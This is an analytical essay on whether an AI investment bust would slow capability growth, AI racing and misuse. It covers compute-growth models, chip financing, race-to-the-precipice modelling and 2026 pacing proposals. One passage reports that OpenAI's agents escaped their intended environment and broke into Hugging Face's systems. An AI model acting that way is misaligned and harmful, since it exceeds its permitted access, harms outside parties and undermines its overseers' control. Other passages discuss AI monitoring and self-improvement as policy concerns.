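dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

E is the compute that researchers use for experiments, λ is how much additional experiments help, and β is how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. As algorithms improve, A^β rises, so researchers need ever more experimental compute to keep improving at the same pace. Over time, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E.

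If training and experimental compute grow together, the two equations combine into

growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

where γ is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1% more training compute. Time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, and the model can reproduce that only if γ is constant. Time-horizon growth is then proportional to compute growth, so halving one halves the other. The paper's estimates are about 0.45 for γ and 0.95 for λ/β, which together imply that doubling compute raises the time horizon by about 85%.

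Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family come in several sizes but share nearly the same algorithms, so they differ mainly in compute. If γ is constant, a log-log plot of time horizon against compute should be a straight line with the same slope for each family. The results roughly fit this pattern over about four orders of magnitude of compute. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation within the groups they compared, and for 95% after they corrected for the fact that the larger Llama models were trained on too little text for their size.

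The test is modest because it has 30 data points, most of the time horizons are estimates from other benchmarks, and the curve flattens a little at the top. It also applies only to the first equation. It compares finished models that use the same algorithms, so it can't show whether researchers would have found better algorithms with more compute, and the forecast depends heavily on that.

The researchers based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, in which growth stays near its old trend until about 2028 and then slows. In the forecast, a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years late, because more of the progress toward a harder milestone has to happen during the years of slower growth. These delays come from a company's ordinary plans, made while money was plentiful, and don't assume a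 bust.

The model leaves out human and AI research labour. Its creators assume that compute limits algorithmic progress, and they say this rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems speed up their own improvement without extra chips. In a variant that includes human researchers, halving compute growth cuts time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. A bust would probably shrink this small difference further, since the investors who pay for chips also pay for staff.

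In the year after publication, capability grew faster than the forecast had assumed. By November 2026, the best systems had reached a time horizon of one working week, about two doublings short of a month. At one doubling every 3.6 months, they would reach a one-month horizon in 2027, two years earlier than the forecast predicted even without a slowdown. Either developers' research compute grew much faster than before, or something else contributed. Public estimates don't suggest that the world's stock of AI chips grew at twice its old rate, so new training methods and research done by AI are both plausible contributors. The proportional rule is still a useful starting point, but it probably overstates how closely progress depends on chips.

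### A worked example

Suppose developers have 100 chips and buy 100 more in a year. Their stock doubles. If a bust halves their purchases, they buy 50 and the stock still grows by 50%. In the model,

new doubling time = old doubling time × ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + growth of stock).

If the time horizon had been doubling every seven months, it would double about every twelve after purchases halved. Such a cut would be severe in financial terms, but progress would continue at more than half its previous pace.

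The damage grows if purchases stay at 50 a year, because each year's 50 chips increase the stock by a smaller percentage. The last column of the table applies the same rule to the faster pace of late 2026.

| | Stock at start | Bought | Growth of stock | Doubling time, from 7 months | Doubling time, from 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bust | 100 | 100 | 100% | 7 months | 3.6 months |
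| Bust, year 1 | 100 | 50 | 50% | 12 months | 6 months |
| Year 2 | 150 | 50 | 33% | 17 months | 9 months |
| Year 3 | 200 | 50 | 25% | 22 months | 11 months |
| Year 4 | 250 | 50 | 20% | 27 months | 14 months |

Progress can also slow without any fall in purchases. If developers had doubled their stock from 100 to 200 and then bought another 100, the stock would again have grown by only 50%. Buyers have to double their purchases every year to keep the stock doubling, so growth slows even if spending stays flat at a record level.

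The real stock has grown faster than in the example. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that it grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year. If purchases were half of what that growth requires, a seven-month doubling time would lengthen to about eleven months.

The example leaves out several things that could change the result a lot. Chips wear out or become too expensive to run. If developers retire 20 of their 100 chips each year, halved purchases take the stock to 130 instead of 180, and the seven-month doubling time becomes about sixteen months. Better and cheaper chips would reduce the slowdown. A bust would probably force memory-chip makers to reverse some of their price rises. If chips became a third cheaper, half the money would buy 75 of them, and with no retirements the doubling time would be under nine months.

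Developers can also move compute from serving customers to research. One that raises the share of its chips used for research from 40% to 60% would get 50% more research compute without buying anything. It can do this only once or twice, and it would lose revenue when it most needs it. Leading developers could also expand for a while by renting capacity that other firms can no longer afford, since Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI.

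### Lead times

Large computing projects take years to build, which limits growth even when money is plentiful. In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI estimated how long a developer must wait for compute at each scale. Renting a few thousand chips takes almost no time, and buying tens of thousands takes about half a year. A very large data centre or the power plant to run it takes two or three years, and a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four or five. Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait.

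Long lead times slow the growth of compute because investors prefer to spend in steps. Nobody knows whether paying for a thousandfold increase at once would earn a return, so they fund a tenfold increase, see what customers pay for the result, and then decide whether to fund the next. The longer each step takes to build, the later that decision comes. OpenAI would have had a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030 if its compute had kept growing at the same rate. Epoch AI's adjustment for lead times moved that date to about 2035.

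The essay predicted that compute growth would slow soon. Spending by the four big companies showed no sign of a slowdown in the third quarter of 2026, even though they pay for much of a data centre before it does any computing. Epoch AI acknowledged that the delay per tenfold increase might be half as long as it assumed. Elon Musk's company xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, rather than the typical one to two years.

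Long lead times would delay a bust's effect on AI progress and then slow the recovery. Most projects near completion would still open, because their owners would have already spent the money and would want the rent. The shortage of new computing capacity would come later, and its length would depend on what companies had cancelled. If they had stopped ordering chips but finished their buildings and power connections, they could fill the buildings with chips within months of funding returning. If chipmakers had abandoned new factories, the shortage might not appear for four years, and more money could not then fix it quickly.

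### Who depends on outside money

The four largest buyers are profitable, but their profits no longer cover all their spending. Chicago Booth (2026) puts their capital spending at about $380 billion in 2025 and roughly double that in 2026, and Epoch AI expects it to exceed their operating cash flow by the end of the year. They issued about $120 billion of bonds in 2025, against an average of $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024. If they could no longer borrow, they would have to cut spending only slightly at first. Their purchases would stay roughly flat, which would slow growth but not come close to stopping it.

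The companies might choose to cut spending more. Shareholders who had lost faith in AI could demand the cash, and a recession would reduce the advertising and cloud income that pays for the chips.

AI developers without another profitable business are more exposed. Cunningham and colleagues point out that these developers' budgets depend largely on what investors expect, not on current revenue. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Epoch AI's study of Anthropic, examines how much investors will lend on such expectations. In November 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan, most of which Anthropic did not have to borrow directly.

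About $34.5 billion of that debt pays for Google-designed chips. A company created for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, the chip designer Broadcom covers most of the loss on $30 billion of the debt. The main part of the supported debt pays 5.75% interest. Lenders wanted 8.5% on the other $4.5 billion, which Broadcom doesn't support and which is repaid last. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres on similar terms, and Google has promised support if the company renting them fails to pay.

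Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. The evidence is good for the period it covers, since lenders arranged much of this debt before Anthropic's revenue took off. But Epoch AI published the study on 12 August, before credit had fully tightened. The arrangement also depends on Broadcom and Google being willing to take on more risk, and a bust would hit them at the same time as Anthropic. Deals already signed should still keep adding compute for a while, because lenders release the chip money in about sixteen stages as equipment arrives, with roughly $24 billion due by summer 2027.

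The Information reached the opposite conclusion after a panel with executives from three companies that rent out AI chips, saying that capital, not compute, was the main bottleneck. Both views can be right because some borrowers have stronger backing than others. Anthropic had rich suppliers to vouch for it. The rental companies, known as neoclouds, often did not, and by October they were in trouble. Parekh relays press reports that CoreWeave had $72 billion of liabilities and a bond yielding more than 15%, and that bond prices implied a more than 60% chance that it would miss payments. Nebius had raised perhaps a fifth of the $250 billion it needed. SB Energy, which SoftBank controls, needed $174 billion and had not yet completed a data centre.

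Financial trouble can also spread between firms. *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis* (Schmedders, 2026) describes Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana, for which a separate company borrowed about $27 billion, roughly 90% of the project's value. The project has $1.12 of cash for every $1 of debt payments due. Meta can leave the lease every four years, though it must then make up part of any loss on the sale. When the rating agency S&P turned negative on Meta, it did the same for the companies that had borrowed for Hyperion and for another Meta site in Texas. A big customer can therefore cause harm without defaulting. If it announces lower spending, lenders may mark down several projects at once and refuse to fund the next one.

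Columbia Business School observes that outside investors have let the build-out grow faster than technology companies' own balance sheets would allow. If those investors left, the build-out would slow. But bankruptcy doesn't destroy chips, so the world would lose only capacity that hadn't been built yet. Takshashila's *The AI Investment Cycle* (2026) predicts that the infrastructure will outlast many of the firms that paid for it, as railways and optical fibre did. Chips lose their value sooner than railway track, but a failed neocloud's machines would keep running under a new owner for a few years.

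Frontier capability depends more on the finances of the strongest developer than on the industry average. Anthropic completed its record share sale in one of the worst weeks of the sell-off, and Google can fund research from its profits. A bust that ruined a dozen weaker companies could leave Anthropic and Google with cheaper chips and more job applicants.

### What happened in the AI winters

Research has slowed before when its funding disappeared. In 1966 an American government committee reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators, and federal support for it nearly vanished. A critical 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill led the British government to stop funding AI research at most universities. AI funding fell again after the market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987.

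These cases are good evidence that research groups can break up and take years to rebuild, but weaker evidence of how much the lack of money contributed to the slowdown, because funders left partly in response to poor results. Some work also continued on small budgets. Yann LeCun and colleagues demonstrated neural networks that read handwritten digits in 1989, and Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published an influential design for networks with memory in 1997.

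A modern AI winter could be worse than earlier ones in one respect, because chips would improve more slowly if AI companies stopped buying them. Computers kept getting faster in the 1970s and 1990s because businesses and households bought them for other purposes, so AI researchers got better machines whether or not anyone funded AI. Today, AI companies pay for much of the most advanced chip production.

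### Could research continue without more compute?

The strongest challenge to the Whitfill model is that AI systems might make up for the missing chips. If they can do research, they can find algorithms that get more from existing hardware, which lets developers run more and better AI researchers on the same chips. AI already does a good deal of this work, so the dispute is about how far it could offset the shortage.

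Even without that loop, the model may overstate how much a freeze would slow progress. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from about twofold to 37-fold. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, so algorithms account for a little under half of the growth in effective compute. If they kept improving at full speed on a frozen stock of chips, a seven-month doubling time would lengthen to about fifteen months. In the Whitfill model, a frozen stock eventually brings growth close to zero, though not at once, since researchers could still run as many experiments as the year before. The actual slowdown would presumably fall somewhere between the two.

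Cunningham and colleagues worked out when AI research would accelerate with no growth in compute or human staff. Their condition is

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1.

They put the first term at about 1 and the third at 6.5. The condition then holds if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research effort by at least 15%. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude had made them about four times as productive over a period in which Anthropic's models gained 16 points. That is an average of 9% a point, which is below the threshold, and the fourfold figure is probably too high. However, recent gains appear to be larger than the average.

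Falling short of 15% means that progress on fixed inputs gradually slows, not that it stops. AI researchers could avoid a plateau without achieving runaway acceleration, which is much harder.

*TasteVal* (2026) studies how well AI systems choose which experiments to run, a factor the 15% calculation omits. Better judgement makes each experiment more productive, so a developer left short of compute by a bust could get by with fewer of them. Putting the study's estimate into an existing forecasting model raised the share of simulations in which better judgement alone produces runaway progress from 51% to 88%. This is a simulated result, and it assumes that judgement keeps improving at its recent rate.

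But making AI researchers smarter may not be enough. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) argues that a fixed number of automated researchers can't sustain exponential growth, just as a country with a fixed number of scientists couldn't. With a fixed stock of chips, their number can grow only if each one needs less compute to run. The steep fall in the price of AI is encouraging, although part of it came from better hardware and thinner profit margins.

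The main reason for doubt is that good algorithms may need large amounts of compute to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is algorithm quality and T is training compute. If both are 10, capability is 100. Doubling A to 20 changes nothing, because the smaller number is still 10. Doubling T as well raises capability to 400. In such a world AI researchers could produce brilliant algorithms throughout a bust and gain nothing from them until someone bought more chips.

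Past algorithmic improvements have helped large training runs much more than small ones, which is some evidence that an investment bust would somewhat slow algorithmic progress. But researchers may have found that kind of algorithm because they expected more compute every year and looked for ways to use it. If they expected a shortage, they would look for methods that work well on small runs, as university laboratories already do. Nobody has tested at the frontier whether large runs benefited more because of what researchers looked for or because algorithmic improvements generally work that way, and the answer may matter more than anything else for how a long bust would turn out.

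*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic, describes the evidence on compute as mixed. Estimates from three areas of AI research suggest that a fully automated workforce could overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas, but not if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Researchers can already predict some results from very small experiments, but no one knows how far that method can go.

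Another limit is time. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. However many engineers there are, they can't do it in ten minutes, because they have to test each change before they know what to try next. A million AI researchers would face the same problem, and would also duplicate one another's work unless something coordinated them.

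Trammell distinguishes three outcomes after full automation. If the tools for dividing up research improve as fast as the research workforce grows, progress explodes as the standard models predict. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the technology itself improves, progress still explodes, but later. If they improve only enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

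This argument is usually a reason to expect less from automated research, but it also implies that a bust would slow research less. If researchers must wait for the results of one experiment before designing the next, extra chips would not have helped them much, so losing those chips slows them less. Trammell thinks a shortage of people and equipment has historically been the tighter limit, which supports the Whitfill model for the past. That may become less true as the number of AI researchers grows.

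For now, research by AI systems looks able to soften a bust's effect on capability but not to cancel it. In one direct test, METR paid for AI agents to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents quickly found cheap improvements but made almost no further progress after a few thousand dollars per run, while human contributors kept making progress with more money. METR published the result in July 2026, so it may already understate what the newest systems can do.

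### When a bust could cause a plateau

If a near halt means a doubling time of two years, the Whitfill model gives a rough estimate of the bust needed to cause one. Starting from a seven-month doubling time and a stock that doubles every year, purchases would have to fall by nearly four-fifths, which would reduce the stock's growth to about 22% a year. Starting from the pace of late 2026, purchases would have to fall by almost nine-tenths. Halving purchases would also be enough from the seven-month starting point, but only if the cut lasted into a fourth year.

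Cuts of that size would have to include the companies that fund themselves from profits. If the neoclouds or even one leading developer failed, spending would not fall that far while Google and its peers kept buying at their present rate. A deep recession might cause such cuts, as might a bust in which shareholders forced every large company to stop building. The cuts would also have to outlast the projects already under construction, and AI systems would have to be unable to make up for the missing chips. A bust could meet all these conditions, but a fall in share prices like that of 2026 is very far from enough.

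*How long do AI companies have to achieve significant capability gains*, a discussion among forecasters, includes the argument that a later slowdown would be more serious because the industry would by then carry much more debt. But AI systems would by then also be doing more of the research, so a crash in 2029 could be far worse for lenders than one in 2027 and still slow capability less.

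## What each slowdown does to racing

A slowdown makes developers more careful about safety only if it changes their reasons for racing, and some of those reasons have little to do with sales or share prices.

### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ (mu), and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so taking more precautions lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

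Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1. The parameter µ determines how much skill matters. When µ is large, teams differ so much in ability that cutting safety rarely changes who wins.

In the simplest version, none of the n teams knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Suppose all of them start at the same level of safety and one cuts its own by a small amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ µ. A win is worth s to it and a rival's win is worth s × (1 − e), so the extra chance gains it ε × s × e ÷ µ. But the team had a 1-in-n chance of winning anyway, and in those cases the cut makes a disaster more likely, which costs it ε ÷ n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens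 at

s = µ ÷ (e × n)

or at complete safety, if the formula gives more than 1.

If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams gamble and strong ones can afford to be careful. If every team knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up:

s = lead ÷ e

If the leader were any more careful than this, the runner-up would do better by cutting enough safety to overtake the leader. The table shows the chance of disaster in five situations, calculated from the model's formulas.

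| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Three teams instead of five | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| Five teams, half the enmity | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, skill matters twice as much | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Three teams, skill matters half as much | 83% | 88% | 88% |

Nobody can measure µ or e for real companies, so the percentages are useful for showing whether a change raises or lowers the risk, not as forecasts. The risk is lowest under ignorance in every row. Having fewer rivals can make a race more dangerous when skill matters a great deal. If each team knows only its own capability, e is 0.5 and µ is 6, the chance of disaster is 0.5% with five teams and 2.1% with two. This is because only weak teams take risks in that version, and a weak team seldom beats four others.

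The model assumes that precautions never help a team win. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), disagrees in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies then took more interest in it. He has an incentive to believe this about his own company, but recruits and customers probably do reward caution to some extent, which would make real races somewhat safer than the formulas imply.

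### When capability stalls

The model has no separate term for the size of the prize, but e can represent it because it measures what a team loses when another team finishes first. If every developer accepted that its next AI system would be no better than its last, finishing first would be worth little and e would shrink. With five teams and µ at 1, teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own, choose complete safety once e falls to 0.2.

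Developers would still compete after such a plateau, but over prices, products and military contracts. A company could win customers by releasing an agent with too few checks. The damage from that would depend on what existing systems can do, since nobody would be rushing to build more powerful ones.

A plateau that developers expect to end is less reassuring, because followers catch up while the leader is stuck. In the model, if capabilities are public and e is 1, a leader whose lead shrinks from 0.4 to 0.1 cuts its safety from 40% to 10%. A long technical plateau could therefore leave several closely matched companies waiting for the same breakthrough, each afraid to spend an extra month on testing once it arrives.

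A capability plateau doesn't change racing if developers don't realise it has happened, because they decide how careful to be based on what they believe. They would keep skimping on safety to reach a system that none of them could build. Public belief in a plateau doesn't stop a race either if the developers disagree. Many outsiders wrongly thought AI had stalled after the "scaling wall" reports of 2024 and the release of GPT-5 in 2025, yet the biggest buyers of computing roughly doubled their capital spending in 2026. Developers also see unreleased results, so they could be the first to recognise a real plateau, and a company about to sell shares would have a strong reason to keep quiet about it.

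### When customers are slow

Slow adoption leaves the incentive to race in place, especially for a developer that wants AI mainly to do AI research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because it was helping to build its successors. A company that believes this has a reason to hurry even if hospitals and law firms take thirty years to adopt its products, and so does a government that wants better cyberweapons.

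Slow adoption could sharpen competition for the customers who do sign up. An organisation that has connected an AI system to its records and trained its staff to use it will find it expensive to switch, so a developer may release a product early to reach customers before its rivals do. But slow sales leave developers with less of their own money to spend on racing, and if investors lose patience, outside funding falls too.

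### When the money runs out

An investment bust would probably reduce the number of rivals, which usually makes the race safer in the model. Armstrong and colleagues thought encouraging teams to merge was the most useful way to reduce their number. A bust might lead to similar consolidation without any encouragement, as stronger companies bought the staff and chips of weaker ones.

The survivors might cut safety to save money, though. When computing is scarce, every chip used to test an AI system for dangerous behaviour is one that isn't training the next system, so skimping on tests gives a developer a larger advantage, which corresponds to a smaller µ in the model. In the table's last row, this effect outweighs the benefit of losing two rivals. But a bust could also raise µ by leaving Google, with its large profits, far ahead of companies that depend on borrowed money. The model doesn't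 show which effect would be larger. Better evidence would be the share of staff and computing that each developer devotes to safety before and after its funding tightens.

Developers could also turn to the state. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) predicted that American AI companies would respond to a bust by shrinking, raising prices and pursuing defence work, which offers more reliable revenue. The Pentagon had already awarded contracts to Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI that summer. Military customers would fund the race but also change it, because a government may regard a rival state's success as close to a disaster (an e near 1), whereas a company can live with a competitor's success.

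Companies that want public money also have a motive to play up that rivalry. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology firms have used newspaper ads, white papers and congressional hearings to promote the idea of a race with China and argue for military partnerships and lighter regulation. The firms did this while private money was plentiful, and a company that had just lost its lenders would need the argument more.

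Chatham House's main claim is that China could gain from an American bust. China funds AI with state investment, subsidies and private capital, and its developers have favoured small, cheap, open models. If American companies retreated to expensive products and government work, Chinese companies could take over much of the market in the rest of the world, as they did with solar panels and electric cars. They could bundle AI with infrastructure projects abroad, and each new system a customer connected would make it harder to switch suppliers. The US government might respond by tightening controls on chip exports.

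This argument is plausible for adoption but weaker for frontier capability, since a country can supply most of the world's chatbots without having the best AI system. The analysis, published in December 2025, also assumes a bust caused partly by a plateau in language models, but the 2026 tests contradict that premise. A plateau would soon make cheap imitations good enough for nearly everyone, whereas many customers would still have a reason to pay for the best models if those kept improving during a bust.

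Showing that a bust had helped China in the race itself would require evidence that Chinese developers' computing budgets held up while American ones fell, and that the gap between the two countries' best models narrowed. The race model suggests that the American leader would then become less careful as its lead shrank.

### The rescue of Nvidia's chief executive

Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia in November 2026 is the clearest recent case of a government stepping in when AI shares fell. *Why Donald Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back* (Madhani and Rugaber, 2026) reports that President Trump worried about the stock market and feared that a Chinese firm would hire Huang and help Beijing pull ahead. Vice President JD Vance and two cabinet secretaries helped persuade the board. *Donald Trump Joined an Nvidia Board Meeting* (Tangermann, 2026) relays a Semafor report that Trump dialled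 into the board's meeting himself. According to Huamani and Madhani, Trump declined to confirm this but took credit for the decision.

Huang also opposed slower AI development. When Amodei repeated his call for it at a San Francisco conference in September, Huang's advice was "Run as fast as you can", according to a Guardian report relayed by Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). So the government's response to falling shares helped restore one of the most powerful opponents of a slowdown.

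Trump gave several reasons at once, and nobody can tell whether fear of China would have been enough without the others. He and Huang are also friends, and Huang had given money towards the president's new ballroom. At the end of 2025 Trump held between $12.5 million and $58 million of Nvidia shares, which the White House says outside institutions manage without his involvement. Washington's earlier deal with Nvidia, which gave the government 15% of the revenue from older chips sold to China, also suggests that beating Beijing wasn't its only concern.

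The episode involved no bailout either. It is decent evidence that this administration would use its influence to support AI share prices, and weaker evidence that it would pay a failing developer's bills. The administration has bought stakes in Intel and other companies, so public ownership of an AI developer is plausible. A loan guarantee, share purchase or large contract for a developer about to run out of money would be much stronger evidence that a bust gives the state a larger role in the race.

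### The pacing proposals of 2026

That summer and autumn, leaders of the two best-known AI developers asked for limits on their own industry. The campaign began long before the November fall in shares. In July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", urging Washington to back an international framework that could slow AI development. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. On 30 July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that no company felt able to slow down alone.

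In August, OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had made enough progress on controlling and monitoring its models to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

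Amodei published his first pacing essay on the weekend of 12 September. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei wanted training to continue, but he thought one or two extra years before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time for safety research.

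AI shares dipped after the essay, reached records on 6 October and fell heavily in November. More detailed proposals appeared that month. Amodei's second essay outlined legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) reported Pachocki's proposal on 23 November. A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that companies would have to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

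The November fall therefore cannot explain why these leaders began to call for restraint. The order of events also doesn't show that their calls caused the fall, which followed weeks of record prices and had better-documented causes. OpenAI's November proposals came after the worst selling, but they developed a position its leaders had taken by the summer. The dates don't show whether falling share prices made those leaders more willing to commit to it or had no effect.

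The companies also had commercial reasons to want a slower race. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when Amodei wrote his first essay, Anthropic was ahead, had made a profit for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to sell shares. A rule that slowed everyone would help it stay ahead. Karpf accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the competitors write the rules, an objection that holds even if Amodei is sincere.

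Investors may have seen a benefit for the big chip buyers too. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* that on the Monday after the essay, Nvidia fell more than 3% while Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. This is what one would expect if each of those companies spends heavily because the others do, and all would be better off spending less. One day of share prices is weak evidence, but if the pattern is real, a bust could make an agreement to slow down more attractive to companies struggling to pay for the race.

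How a company acts when funding is easy to raise would reveal more about its motives than the date of an essay. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, as it promised while it was ahead. That is a small sacrifice compared with holding back a finished model for six months while a rival releases one.

### Whether the proposals would calm the race

In the race model, if only one team becomes more careful, it is more likely to lose to a less careful one. An agreement can help only if each company can trust the others to keep it, so embedded evaluators matter more than they might seem to. Some kinds of coordination between competitors are also legally difficult, as Amodei acknowledges, and would need the government's help.

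OpenAI's preferred measure creates a different problem. Pachocki's limits would rest partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model that always gave the correct continuation a one-in-ten chance would have a perplexity of 10, and better models score lower. Perplexity measures what a model learns in pre-training, so it could miss much of what reinforcement learning adds later. GPT-4.5 would presumably have looked more advanced than o1 on perplexity, even though o1 scored higher on Epoch AI's index.

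In November OpenAI published figures for how its perplexity had improved and, as Mowshowitz notes, called on other developers to publish theirs. If they all did so without agreeing on limits, they would move closer to the version of the model in which everyone knows everyone's capability, which is more dangerous than the version in which nobody knows anything. Publishing is therefore a risk unless developers reach an agreement, in which case the figures would help them detect cheating.

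A bust would make an agreement easier to negotiate because fewer companies would be involved. It could also make the agreement harder to keep, since a developer with large debts may need the higher prices it can charge for a better model. The temptation to break a speed limit would be greatest just before a debt payment was due.

That autumn, the White House arranged an incident-reporting hotline with China. Amodei welcomed it but still insisted on export controls. A hotline falls far short of limiting development, but a government committed to winning at any cost would have had little reason to set one up.

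### The politics of restraint after a crash

Binding limits also need public support, and campaigners disagree about how a crash would affect it. In *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, Remmelt Ellen, an activist who wants strict limits on AI companies, argues that a crash would help. Ellen expects that companies short of money would be too weak and distracted to fight restrictions, journalists would turn on them, and people would be angry about the wasted money and the harm. Artists, environmentalists, workers and privacy campaigners already had their own complaints, and together they could win limits on computing, rules against taking data without permission, and liability for faulty products.

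Benjamin Todd expected a crash to hurt people who warn about AI. The public might see them as alarmists who had fallen for another bubble, and legislators would feel less urgency. He didn't think this reaction would be rational. A 50% fall in AI shares might push back his own forecast for transformative AI by a couple of years, but it wouldn't much change his view of how many resources should go to safety. Todd also worried that safety organisations could face funding cuts just as they lost influence, because many of their donors hold shares in AI companies and a crash would probably reduce those donors' other investments too.

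Ellen also expects scepticism about powerful AI to peak after a crash, and anyone still talking about it to be ridiculed. The two mainly disagree about whether restraint depends on people believing in powerful AI. Ellen thinks it doesn't, because a limit on computing slows a dangerous system whatever reason voters had for supporting the limit. But a law that people pass because they think AI is useless may not cover the dangerous cases. For example, it could restrict data scraping and new data centres without restricting what a company does with self-improving AI on chips it already owns.

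Readers of Ellen's post doubted that a crash would weaken the strongest companies for long, because those companies have rich owners or backers, could cut research spending quickly, and would then benefit from cheap computing. Ellen accepted much of this, but also worried that researchers freed from investors' demands might use the cheap chips to invent better methods. Shortly before the Trump administration took office, he had already feared that its ties to technology investors would lead it to back the race whether or not AI was needed. The rescue of Huang fits that fear fairly well.

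The aftermath of the dotcom crash offers some support for Ellen's view of timing. The United States passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, a strict law on company accounts, in the same month that WorldCom went bankrupt. Public anger at failed companies can produce binding rules quickly. But Congress was responding to investors' losses, and the act did almost nothing to restrict internet technology. An AI crash might likewise bring tough rules on chip leases and hidden debt without restricting dangerous research.

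Autumn 2026 doesn't test either view well. AI leaders were calling for limits during the worst weeks of the fall in share prices, and fear of a pause in data-centre building was one of its causes, so people still took restraint seriously. But a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in those same weeks made it difficult to dismiss AI as a fad. Todd's warning applies best to a crash that people interpret as proof that the technology has failed. His funding worry also depends on which shares fall. Nvidia lost nearly half its value, but Anthropic's record share sale gave some of the donors he had in mind a public market for their stakes.

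Ellen's view would gain support if legislators passed binding limits on AI development within a year or two of a deep crash, and the limits survived the industry's recovery. The support would be stronger if the strictest laws passed in the places where AI companies had lost the most lobbying power. Todd's view would gain support if polls showed concern about advanced AI falling along with share prices, if sponsors dropped safety bills and cited the crash, or if safety organisations lost grants from donors whose AI shares had collapsed. Evidence for both views could appear in the same year, for example if voters blocked new data centres while their representatives lost interest in the models being trained in existing ones.

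## What each slowdown does to misuse

Someone who wants to do harm with AI needs access to only one capable system, while protection requires thousands of organisations to adopt new tools and to find and repair their weak points. Average adoption is therefore a poor guide to the threat. By the Census Bureau's count, about a fifth of American firms use AI, but that figure doesn't cover use by criminal gangs.

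In an invented example, 10,000 organisations run the same faulty program and a gang has time to attack 50 of them a year. The gang has 6,000 possible targets if 40% of the organisations install the fix and 2,000 if 80% do, so it can still attack 50 in either case. The fix protects each organisation that installs it, but the number of victims doesn't fall until almost all of them have.

Attackers can also tolerate less reliable AI. An attacker who succeeds against only 2% of 1,000 targets still gets into 20 of them, whereas closing 98% of 1,000 holes leaves a defender with 20 still open. METR's time horizon at 50% success overstates the length of task most employers can rely on AI to complete, but it may be about right for an attacker who can keep retrying unnoticed.

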